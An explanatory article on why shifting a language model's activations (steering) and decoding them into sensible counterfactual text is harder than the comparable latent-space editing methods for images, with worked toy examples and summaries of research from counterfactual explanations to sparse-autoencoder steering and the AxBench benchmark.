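# Why it is hard to steer a language model's latent space and sample sensible text from it

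## How language models represent text, and what a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered version of an input for which a machine-learning model gives a different answer. Suppose a model rates restaurant reviews and gives one four stars. If changing a phrase in the review makes the model give it five, the changed review is a counterfactual explanation of the four-star rating. Comparing the two versions gives a reader some idea of what the rating depended on.

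There is an established method for producing such pairs of images. An encoder turns the picture into a vector (a list of numbers), someone shifts the vector in a direction associated with a property such as smiling, and a decoder turns the shifted vector back into a picture. Language models also compute with vectors, and researchers have found directions in them associated with sentiment, refusal, flattery and many other properties. However, the method only partly works for text. After its vectors are shifted, a language model often repeats itself or drifts off topic, and even a fluent result may differ from the original in far more than the one property.

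### From tokens to activations to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After "So long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one.

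The computation starts from a table that holds one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that steering studies still use, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token of the input gets its vector from the table, and then 32 layers update these vectors one after another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions. An attention block adds information that it gathers from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones, which is how the vector for "waiter" can come to reflect the "rude" in front of it. A feed-forward block then adds the result of a further computation on that one vector. For a given position,

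h(layer 5) = h(layer 4) + attention + feed-forward,

and likewise for every other layer. The vector h at one token and one layer is an activation, or hidden state.

Llama 3.1 8B represents a ten-token review as ten activations in each of its 32 layers, not as a single vector for the whole text. These 320 activations contain about 1.3 million numbers. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so changing the fourth token does not change the activations at the third.

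To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's activation at the last position by another table, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a vocabulary of four tokens, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

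The next step is to choose a token. Always taking the most probable one produces generic, repetitive text. Drawing at random according to the probabilities gives more varied text, but the vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens, which together come up often enough to produce strange sentences. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

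The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. One different draw near the beginning can therefore change all the text after it. These random draws are the model's sampling noise, and they can make the same prompt give a different text on every run.

### Latent space and steering

A latent space is the space of vectors in which a model represents its data. For a language model the term usually means the activations at one chosen layer, so in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 dimensions. Some other systems contain an encoder that computes one vector for a whole text. That vector is an embedding, and it is the nearest thing in language to the single vector that stands for a picture. (Many papers also use "embedding" for the starting vector of each token, which is something else.)

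Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) takes as its starting point. The hypothesis is that each broad property of a text, such as toxicity, has its own roughly straight direction in the space of the model's activations. A concept direction is a vector along which a named property is supposed to change. Researchers often compute one by averaging the differences between activations from contrasting examples, but the resulting vector may not actually control the property.

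The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the concept direction, and α the steering strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses this form at a single layer, with α setting both the sign and the size of the change to the activation. The model's weights stay the same. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), such a change can, among other things, make answers more concise, fill them with emoji, bring in a particular subject, or make the model more likely to refuse an unsafe request.

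A toy case shows the arithmetic. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers and whose vocabulary has only two tokens, "rude" and "friendly". The first number serves directly as the score for "rude" and the second as the score for "friendly". After "Excellent lobster and decor, but" the activation is h = (2, 1), and softmax gives "rude" a probability of 0.73. Now take v = (−0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one that points away from "rude" and towards "friendly". With α = 2,

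h' = (2, 1) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 2.6),

and the probability of "friendly" goes from 0.27 to 0.86. With α = −2 the activation becomes (3.2, −0.6), and "rude" rises to 0.98.

The formula puts no limit on α. At α = 20 it gives (−10, 17), a vector nearly nine times as long as the one the text produced. This does no harm in the toy model, where "friendly" becomes certain. In a real model, people usually apply the push at a middle layer, and the remaining layers have to process a vector that may be unlike any they received in training.

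A value of α is also hard to interpret by itself, because the typical length of an activation differs across layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. If h in the toy case has a typical length, α = 2 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is already a large shift.

### Where counterfactual explanations come from

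In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for organisations to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns what would have changed the outcome without needing to know how the model works.

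They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p' if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and so describes what they call the "closest possible world", following the philosopher David Lewis. The statement is only about the model, so it requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world, unlike a counterfactual in the stricter causal sense.

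Finding such an explanation is a search. For an original input x and a desired answer y', one looks for the x' that makes

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

as small as possible, where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises a wrong answer and the second penalises a large change. Raising λ step by step forces the answer to come out right.

Wachter and colleagues found that this search can return impossible results even on a very small problem. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. The search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. A related problem was already known in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label, apparently because the altered image lies slightly outside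 the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for the result to be a *possible* world as a close one.

Text makes the search harder. An income can go up by a pound, but no word lies one small step from "rude" in the direction of "friendly". *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) says that methods for tables of numbers do poorly on language because the set of possible changes is huge and discrete, and adds that the result has to be grammatical and fit its context. David Martens and Foster Provost avoided most of this difficulty by only deleting words. They removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages as adult, and Wachter and colleagues regard this as the machine-learning work closest to their own. A latent space is attractive because it seems to make small steps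 possible again.

### Three tests, applied to a restaurant review

A counterfactual text must be valid, minimal and plausible. It is valid if the explained model's answer changes, minimal if little else changes, and plausible if somebody could have written it.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduces a collection of restaurant reviews in which people edited real reviews to change one aspect of the meal and keep everything else the same. The paper illustrates this with an invented review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", rated four stars out of five. Suppose a classifier also gives it four stars, and someone wants to know why it did not give five. The first edit below and its rating come from the paper. The other three edits are made up, each to fail one test.

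| Text | Classifier's rating | Words changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 | – | original |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 | 2 of 7 | passes all three tests |
| Excellent lobster and decor, but impolite waiter. | 4 | 1 of 7 | not valid |
| Perfect pizza, sunny terrace, really charming host. | 5 | 7 of 7 | not minimal |
| Excellent lobster and decor, but excellent excellent. | 5 | 2 of 7 | not plausible |

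The pizza review gets five stars, but we can't tell from it whether the food, the terrace or the host changed the rating. The last edit is as small as the good one and also flips the rating, but it only shows how the classifier treats text that no customer would write, which may have little to do with how it treats real reviews.

Even the good edit leaves some doubt about which word mattered, because it changes "but" to "and" as well as "rude" to "friendly", and a classifier could be reacting to the conjunction. Abraham and colleagues also give five stars to "Excellent lobster and decor", which doesn't mention the waiter. If the classifier agrees, removing the complaint is enough to earn the fifth star, and the review doesn't need to call the waiter friendly. One counterfactual rarely settles what a decision depended on, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different ones.

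The tests also conflict, because the surest way to flip an answer is to make a large change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to alter the description of a house so that their own estimate of its price would cross $1.5 million. In 46% of the cases where the price had to go up, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house the data allowed, which is valid but nearly useless. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most of the models' edits were too small to change the answer.

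### The explained model and the generator

A counterfactual explanation can involve two models. The explained model is the one whose behaviour somebody wants to understand, here the classifier that assigns star ratings. The generator writes the altered text.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, explain a fixed classifier using a separate language model trained to fill in blanks. The method blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, has the generator fill them in given the desired label, and searches for the smallest share of blanks that changes the classifier's answer. It changed the answer for all 5,000 film reviews tested. On average, the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted was 17% of the original review's length. To assess fluency, Ross and colleagues measured how poorly a third language model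 predicted each word of a text from the rest, then divided the figure for the edited text by the figure for the original. The ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference. These results are a fair baseline for steering, since the method dates from 2020 and doesn't shift activations.

The model being explained can also generate its own counterfactuals, as in the house-price experiment. If it is a language model that writes open-ended text, it gives no single answer for a counterfactual to change. For that case, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, attach a classifier to the output, such as one that detects toxic language, and treat the model and classifier as one system. Because the output varies from run to run, they look for changes to the prompt that alter the probability of a toxic answer.

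Keeping the roles separate matters most when the generator tends to produce certain features together. If it often adds an exclamation mark when it writes about friendly waiters, the punctuation may raise the rating, and the explanation will wrongly attribute the increase to the mention of a friendly waiter.

### Encode, move, decode

The method that works for images encodes the input x as a vector z, moves the vector, for example to z' = z + αv, and decodes z' into a new input x'. It then runs the model being explained on x' to see whether its answer has changed.

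*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating counterfactual explanations for rows of tabular data. An encoder and a decoder are trained together so that each class has a few central points in the latent space. To explain a decision, the method encodes the row, draws a straight line from the resulting vector to a central point of the desired class, and decodes a series of points along the line. Points near the start decode to rows close to the original, and points near the end decode to rows more typical of the new class, so the user can choose how much closeness to give up for plausibility. The method depends on a smooth decoder, one that maps nearby vectors to similar rows, and the training objective encourages this smoothness.

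An ordinary language model has no such encoder and decoder. Encoding a review gives hundreds of activations, and someone has to choose which to move. The model also has no function that turns a shifted activation back into a review. Its remaining layers only give probabilities for the next token, and a full text requires sampling many tokens one after another. Steering also affects only tokens that the model has yet to write. To get a friendlier version of an existing review, the model has to write it again, and even with no steering (α = 0) it might write a different one.

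## How latent spaces differ between image generators and language models

Encoding a picture, moving its code through the latent space and decoding the result can work very well. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presented StylEx, a Google system that explains an image classifier by changing one number in a picture's code at a time. The method depends on many features of StylEx's design, most of which a language model lacks.

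### StylEx, step by step

StylEx builds on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. StyleGAN2, the GAN that StylEx uses, first converts the vector into a longer list of numbers called style coordinates, which feed into the generator's layers. Earlier research had found that a single style coordinate often controls a single visible property.

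Lang and colleagues trained a generator, a discriminator and an encoder together. The generator had to reproduce each training picture from the encoder's vector and the output of the classifier they wanted to explain. The training penalised copies that differed from the original, that the discriminator could recognise as fake, or that changed the classifier's answer. The last penalty encourages the latent space to include the features the classifier uses. Without it, a GAN trained on photographs of retinas may leave out the small signs of disease that a diagnostic classifier relies on, and its latent space then has no coordinate for them.

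The next step is to find the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. To find what raises the score for "dog", the search starts with pictures the classifier labels "cat". It moves one style coordinate up and then down, decodes both results, and records how much the "dog" score rises. After doing this for every coordinate, it keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise, excluding coordinates that raise the score in both directions. It then sets aside the pictures on which that change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the top coordinates controlled the shape of the eyes, whether the mouth was open, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped.

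To explain a classifier's answer for one picture, StylEx ranks the coordinates by their effect on that answer and decodes a separate version of the picture for each changed coordinate. If no single change flips the answer, it can combine changes, adding the one with the greatest further effect at each step. One diseased leaf needed three changes before the classifier labelled it healthy.

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise and name the changes that StylEx's coordinates produce. Some participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed that attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for coordinates that an earlier method chose from a standard StyleGAN2. Guessing would give 50%. Other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone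 used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of a classifier that estimates age, and the descriptions had a word in common for all but one of StylEx's coordinates. The tests did not cover whether recognising and naming the changes helped anyone predict what the classifier would do with a new picture.

The researchers also counted how often changing at most ten attributes flipped the classifier's answer, using 1,000 random pictures for each classifier.

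| What the classifier judges | Flipped, standard generator | Flipped, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because the standard generator produced only healthy-looking ones. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping the classifier's decision on 94% of the pictures took changes to 40 attributes, which is not a minimal edit. It also helps that each generator handles one narrow kind of picture, such as faces or leaves, whereas people expect a language model to write about anything.

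### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

Even for images, having a latent space doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) tried a more direct search in the latent space of an autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input. They followed the classifier's gradient, repeatedly moving the vector in the direction that most increased the score for the desired class. This produced only adversarial examples, with changes too small to see.

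An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Finding one is mathematically the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, because both involve searching for a nearby input to which the model gives a different answer. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", and philosophers have since disagreed about what separates the two.

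Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that changing an input explains a decision only if the altered quantities mean something to the person receiving the explanation. An applicant understands what it would take to earn £15,000 more, but a list of new pixel values explains nothing. Shortening the list doesn't help. Browne and Swift cite Su and colleagues, who could usually make an image classifier fail by altering a single pixel.

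Freiesleben (2020) argues instead, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, that an adversarial example must get a wrong answer, while a counterfactual need not. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because the smallest change that turned its answer from 3 to 9 would produce a real 9. Actual classifiers are reliable only on pictures similar to their training data, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The nearest input that gets a different answer will probably lie outside that part, where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

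Freiesleben's condition separates the two concepts, but it doesn't identify the useless edits. If a classifier recognizes railway carriages partly by the tracks, editing only the tracks can produce a wrong answer and still explain the classifier very well. The trouble with invisible edits, as Browne and Swift describe, is that nobody can tell from them what the classifier responded to.

Farid and colleagues got more meaningful changes by adding a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. They mixed noise into the original picture's latent vector and had the diffusion model remove it, while the classifier's gradient pushed each step towards the desired class. The denoising kept the result close to realistic pictures. A filter also compared the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with the diffusion model's own direction for that class and dropped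 the gradient where the two differed too much.

On a varied collection of photographs, the version without the filter flipped the classifier's answer for 98.4% of pictures. One filtered version flipped 83.1%, but its pictures were more realistic. Their FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, was 14.0, compared with 21.7 without the filter.

The edits could also reveal real weaknesses in the classifier. To correct its mistake on a young bald eagle, the method gave the bird an adult's white head. Farid and colleagues then collected photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong.

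Plain gradient search does sometimes work. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) used it to make visible changes to faces, such as removing a smile. They searched a StyleGAN3 latent space that represents a face's roughly 200,000 pixel values with 512 numbers. Perhaps 512 numbers are too few to express the fine patterns that fool a classifier, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The method had trouble with faces that the latent space represented badly. For three of them, encoding and decoding alone altered the profile, eyes or hair.

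Decoders can also change parts of a picture unrelated to the edit. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating which region matters to the classifier and restoring the original pixels everywhere else. On a test with smiles, it flipped 99.6% of the classifier's answers and reached an FID of 2.2, compared with 13.6 for a version of Farid and colleagues' method.

### An image method that resembles steering

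Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use almost the same formula as steering. A large pretrained image model, which stays unchanged, turns the picture into a vector z. The edit is

z' = z + δv,

where v is a direction from a dictionary and δ says how far to move along it. Some of their dictionaries come from labelled attributes and others from patterns in unlabelled pictures. A diffusion model then decodes z' into a picture. The whole edit takes one addition and one decoding, with no gradients, and can be up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier methods.

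Three precautions make such a simple edit work. Bender and colleagues train the decoder on pairs of pictures and their vectors, so it learns to decode the same space in which they make the edit. They limit the movement along v to the range found in real data. They also run the decoder backwards on the original picture to find the noise from which it would reproduce that picture, then start from the same noise when decoding the edited vector. Details unrelated to the edit therefore tend to stay the same.

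In one experiment with a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, edits along one direction produced 40 confirmed flips in the classifier's predictions. The direction was automatically labeled "tracks", but the decoded pictures showed that it stood more specifically for a central view down a receding track. Retraining the classifier with such counterfactuals raised its accuracy, averaged over combinations of car type and tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. Decoding the direction into pictures was also useful in itself, because the label alone would have misled people.

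### What a language model has instead

StyleGAN3 represents a whole face with one vector of 512 numbers, while a language model produces a separate vector for each token at each layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an open model from 2019, each of these vectors has 768 numbers, so a 100-token text produces 76,800 numbers in a single layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a text of the same length produces 409,600 numbers per layer.

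An image encoder compresses its input, while a language model greatly expands it. Picking one token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 100 tokens take 1,700 bits, or a little over 200 bytes. One layer's activations for those 100 tokens take up about 800 kilobytes, at two bytes per number. Only a tiny fraction of the possible activations can correspond to any text.

Steering a language model also requires choosing which activations to move. Suppose the text contains "rude waiter" and steering moves only the activation at "waiter" towards friendliness. The activation at "rude" doesn't change, and the attention blocks in later layers can still use it at every following position.

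**Language models have no known distribution to draw from.** A GAN's generator learns to make pictures from random vectors drawn from a simple distribution, often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one. To make a new picture, one can draw another vector from that distribution and decode it. The distribution also gives some warning when an edit has gone too far, but *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) notes that a search for a counterfactual can still end up outside the distribution.

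*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how a known distribution makes it possible to change an image's class. The researchers trained a model to map Gaussian vectors to the latent vectors of each class and back. Mapping a latent vector back to a Gaussian vector removes much of the information about its class, and mapping it forward again with a different label adds the new class. On handwritten digits, the classifier gave the desired answer for 98.7% of the changed images, against 82.8% for a gradient search using the same encoder and decoder.

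Language models are trained to predict the next token. Nothing in this training makes their activations follow a distribution that researchers could write down and sample from, though they can train a second model to approximate the actual distribution.

After an edit at layer 15, a language model's remaining layers have to turn the edited activation into text, much as an image generator's decoder turns a vector into a picture. Those layers were trained only on activations that text produced. The difference from image generators is partly one of degree, because Bender and colleagues' decoder was also trained only on vectors from real pictures, and it may fail if an edit goes far beyond them. But their decoder turns one vector into one picture, whereas a language model's later layers have to combine the edited activation with those of all the other tokens, and do so again for each new token.

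**Tokens instead of pixels.** A pixel can become slightly brighter, and a smile can widen by degrees, but text changes in jumps. In the toy model of steering, with activation (2, 1) and concept direction (−0.6, 0.8), the scores for "rude" and "friendly" are equal when

2 − 0.6α = 1 + 0.8α,

which gives α ≈ 0.71. If the model always picks the likelier token, it writes "rude" at any lower steering strength and "friendly" at any higher one. Random sampling makes the probabilities change smoothly, but each text still contains one word or the other.

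These jumps also hinder gradient search. Farid and colleagues, like Goldwasser and Hooker, calculate how a small movement of the latent vector would change the decoded picture and therefore the classifier's score. With text, a small movement usually leaves every chosen token the same, so the score doesn't change and the gradient gives no direction. A slightly larger movement may replace a word and change the score abruptly.

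An advantage of discrete text is that a reader can find every change by comparing the two versions, but the change may still be uninformative. Browne and Swift regard letters, like pixels, as raw data with little meaning of their own, and a misspelling that flips a classifier's star rating reveals little about how the classifier treats complaints about waiters.

### How one token changes the rest of the text

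Each token a language model samples becomes part of its input for every later step. If one run continues "but the waiter was" with "rude" and another with "friendly", the two runs have different activations from that word onwards and different probabilities for the next token.

A small chance of choosing different tokens at each step can make two runs diverge quickly. Suppose two runs from the same prompt have a 95% chance of choosing the same token at each step, as long as their texts still match. The chance that they match for 20 tokens is 36%, and for 100 tokens it is 0.6%. After the first mismatch, the 95% no longer applies, because the model is now continuing two different texts.

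Differences that appear later in a steered text can mislead researchers about what the steering did. If steering replaces "rude" with "friendly" in a restaurant review and the model goes on to mention a free dessert, the dessert may be the reason the review gets a fifth star. Always choosing the most likely token would make the output repeatable, but "friendly" would still be part of the context and could still lead to the dessert. Researchers therefore have to measure how much texts diverge without steering before they can attribute a difference to it.

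The image method of Bender and colleagues reuses the recovered noise, which preserves most of the unrelated detail. Zeng and colleagues copy the pixels from the rest of the original image. The rest of a text can be copied too, but the copied words may no longer fit. For example, "friendly waiter" clashes with a following sentence about complaining to the manager.

### Searching for a single vector behind a sentence

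In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tried to supply the missing latent code, one vector per sentence. Other researchers had trained text autoencoders to get such vectors. Subramani and colleagues left GPT-2 unchanged and searched for a vector that would make it produce a given sentence. They called this a steering vector, but "sentence vector" is clearer here because it stands for a whole sentence.

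The search starts from a random vector z, which the method adds to GPT-2's activations at a chosen place. It then adjusts z by gradient descent to make the target sentence as probable as possible. For a sentence with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it maximises

log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …

To decode, the researchers gave GPT-2 only a start marker and the vector, and let it pick the likeliest token at each step.

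This worked well when the vector was added in the middle of the network. The test sentences came from films, books, news and Wikipedia. Subramani and colleagues scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words and reaches 100 for a perfect copy. Adding the vector in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers gave 100, or 99.8 if they added it only at the first step. Adding it to the starting token vectors gave 34, and adding it just before the final scores gave 7. In the book sample, 63 of the 64 sentences came back perfectly from each of eight random starting vectors.

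GPT-2 reproduced real sentences from the vectors more accurately than sentences with shuffled words, and it did worst on random tokens, so the method depends on what the model has learned about language. Longer sentences were also harder to recover.

Subramani and colleagues then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp review sentences separately, took the difference between the two averages, and added multiples of it to the vectors of new sentences. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at multiples of 0.5 and 1, and "bland" became "tasty" at 1.5, which is close to an ideal counterfactual. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same up to 1, turned into "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. So a larger movement can give a better sentence than a smaller one, and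 the vector arithmetic doesn't indicate in advance which multiple will work. The method performed about as well as several text autoencoders, while systems based on machine translation did much better.

The researchers also decoded points on the straight line between two sentence vectors. They describe the results as well formed and gradually changing in meaning, but one of their two examples is less convincing. In it, GPT-2 produced "four years ago" between a sentence about the food at a place called Four Peaks and one about being young. The phrase is grammatical but has little to do with either sentence.

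Drawing new vectors worked worst. Subramani and colleagues measured the mean and variance of each dimension over 4,000 sentence vectors, then drew 24 new vectors, treating the dimensions as independent and normally distributed. Five produced full sentences, and the other 19 produced single tokens or phrases. So although they had a vector that reproduced each existing sentence almost perfectly, they had no reliable way to sample a new sentence. A better model of the distribution might have done better, because independent draws ignore any relationships between the dimensions.

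## Finding a concept direction and testing whether it controls the text

Subramani and colleagues got their sentiment direction by subtracting one average vector from another. Researchers still commonly find concept directions this way, using averages of a model's ordinary activations. They also use the weights of a linear classifier or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Each method gives a vector v for steering, but some of these vectors control the text much better than others.

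### Three ways to compute a direction

The difference of means needs one group of texts with the property and one without it. One runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Here are four invented reviews, in a model whose activations have only two numbers:

| | Short review | Long review |
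|---|---|---|
| Friendly | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Rude | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |

The friendly reviews average (4, 2) and the rude ones (2, 2), so their difference is v = (2, 0). Adding v to the short rude review gives (3, 1), which is the short friendly one. Adding it to the long rude review gives the long friendly one. In both cases, adding v changes the tone without changing the length.

In a real model, researchers have to choose which tokens' activations to record. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. To get a direction for short-sightedness, Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat twice on each question, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer token. The direction was the average difference between the two activations over 250 questions.

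The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For most of Braun's 36 datasets, the directions found from 100 questions and from 500 questions had a similarity above 0.9. But seven ways of prompting for the same behaviour, with different wording around the questions, gave directions with similarities as low as 0.07. These directions steered about equally well on average, so a behaviour doesn't have a single direction that every method will find.

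A linear classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for texts with the property and low for the others. The weight vector w then serves as the direction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the name "concept activation vector" for such a vector in 2018.

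With w = (1, −1), the classifier separates the four reviews, since w·h is 2 for both friendly reviews and 0 for both rude ones. The difference of means is a worse detector because it uses only the first number, which is 3 for both the short friendly review and the long rude one. The classifier also subtracts the second number, which removes the effect of length.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, while keeping most of them at zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

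z = s(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here z is the list of features, s sets values below a threshold to zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty for each feature that isn't zero. A feature fires when its value is above zero. Each feature has its own encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and its own row of decoder weights, d, which the decoder adds to the rebuilt activation when it does. This row is the concept direction. A language model then usually reads the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and writes a label for it.

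Jørgensen and Hansen steer by fixing one feature at a chosen value c and adding back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

h' = h + (c − z_f)d,

where z_f is the feature's value before the change. It is ordinary steering, except that the strength varies from token to token.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Suppose we steer the short rude review by adding the classifier's weights, w = (1, −1), to its position, (1, 1). The result is (2, 0), which the classifier scores 2, the same as a real friendly review. But the short friendly review is at (3, 1), and moving from there to (2, 0) takes half of (−2, −2), the step from a long review to a short one. Steering has therefore made the review shorter as well as friendlier. The classifier gives the second number a weight of −1 because that number helps it detect tone, even though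 friendliness doesn't lower the number.

Jørgensen and Hansen use the decoder row as the direction for a similar reason. Encoder weights detect a feature, and detecting it well may require weights that have little to do with the feature itself.

A model's activations can also represent a property that has little effect on its text. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on models' activations to detect whether a reply was appropriate, meaning that it helped with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. The classifiers reached about 90% accuracy on Llama 2's chat model and 85% on Mistral's. Yet Mistral complied with 89% of the test prompts, and Llama 2 with 48%.

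The same paper was an early test of whether the directions that best detect a concept also steer best. Von Rütte and colleagues tried several concepts, including truthfulness, humour and creativity, on four models from 2023. They scored steering by how much it changed the probability of the concept appearing, divided by how much worse the model became at predicting good ordinary text. The classifier detected concepts best, but averaged over the concepts, the difference of means steered better on three of the four models. On one Mistral model, for example, it scored 0.41 to the classifier's 0.20. The classifier steered better only on Llama 2's chat model, by 0.26 to 0.22. Better detection was clearly associated with better steering only for truthfulness, the concept that most earlier work had studied.

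Steering with an SAE feature can have a different effect from the one its label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that fires on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", so strengthening it should produce more disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, about a third of the typical length of an activation vector, only 34% did. The model instead wrote in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought.

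Most of those contemplative answers also repeated themselves. Only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering had a side effect with less repetition when a feature in Gemma-2-2B was tested. Pushing against the feature's direction reduced disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, as its label would predict, but the model also wrote as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. Nearly nine in ten of these answers were free of heavy repetition.

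It isn't clear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent case, but they attribute this to the text already breaking down at the strengths where the voice changed. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that features rarely score highly on both how well they match their input and how strongly they affect the output.

### AxBench and the reply to it

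*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and finetuning on 500 concepts taken from SAE labels. It tested two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as negative examples.

To test steering, they gave the model ten general instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model judged each response on three points, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each:

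- whether the response included the concept
- whether it related to the instruction
- whether it was fluent

The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), and is set to zero if any of the three scores is zero. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. This prevents a method from getting a high score by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to every question.

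Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

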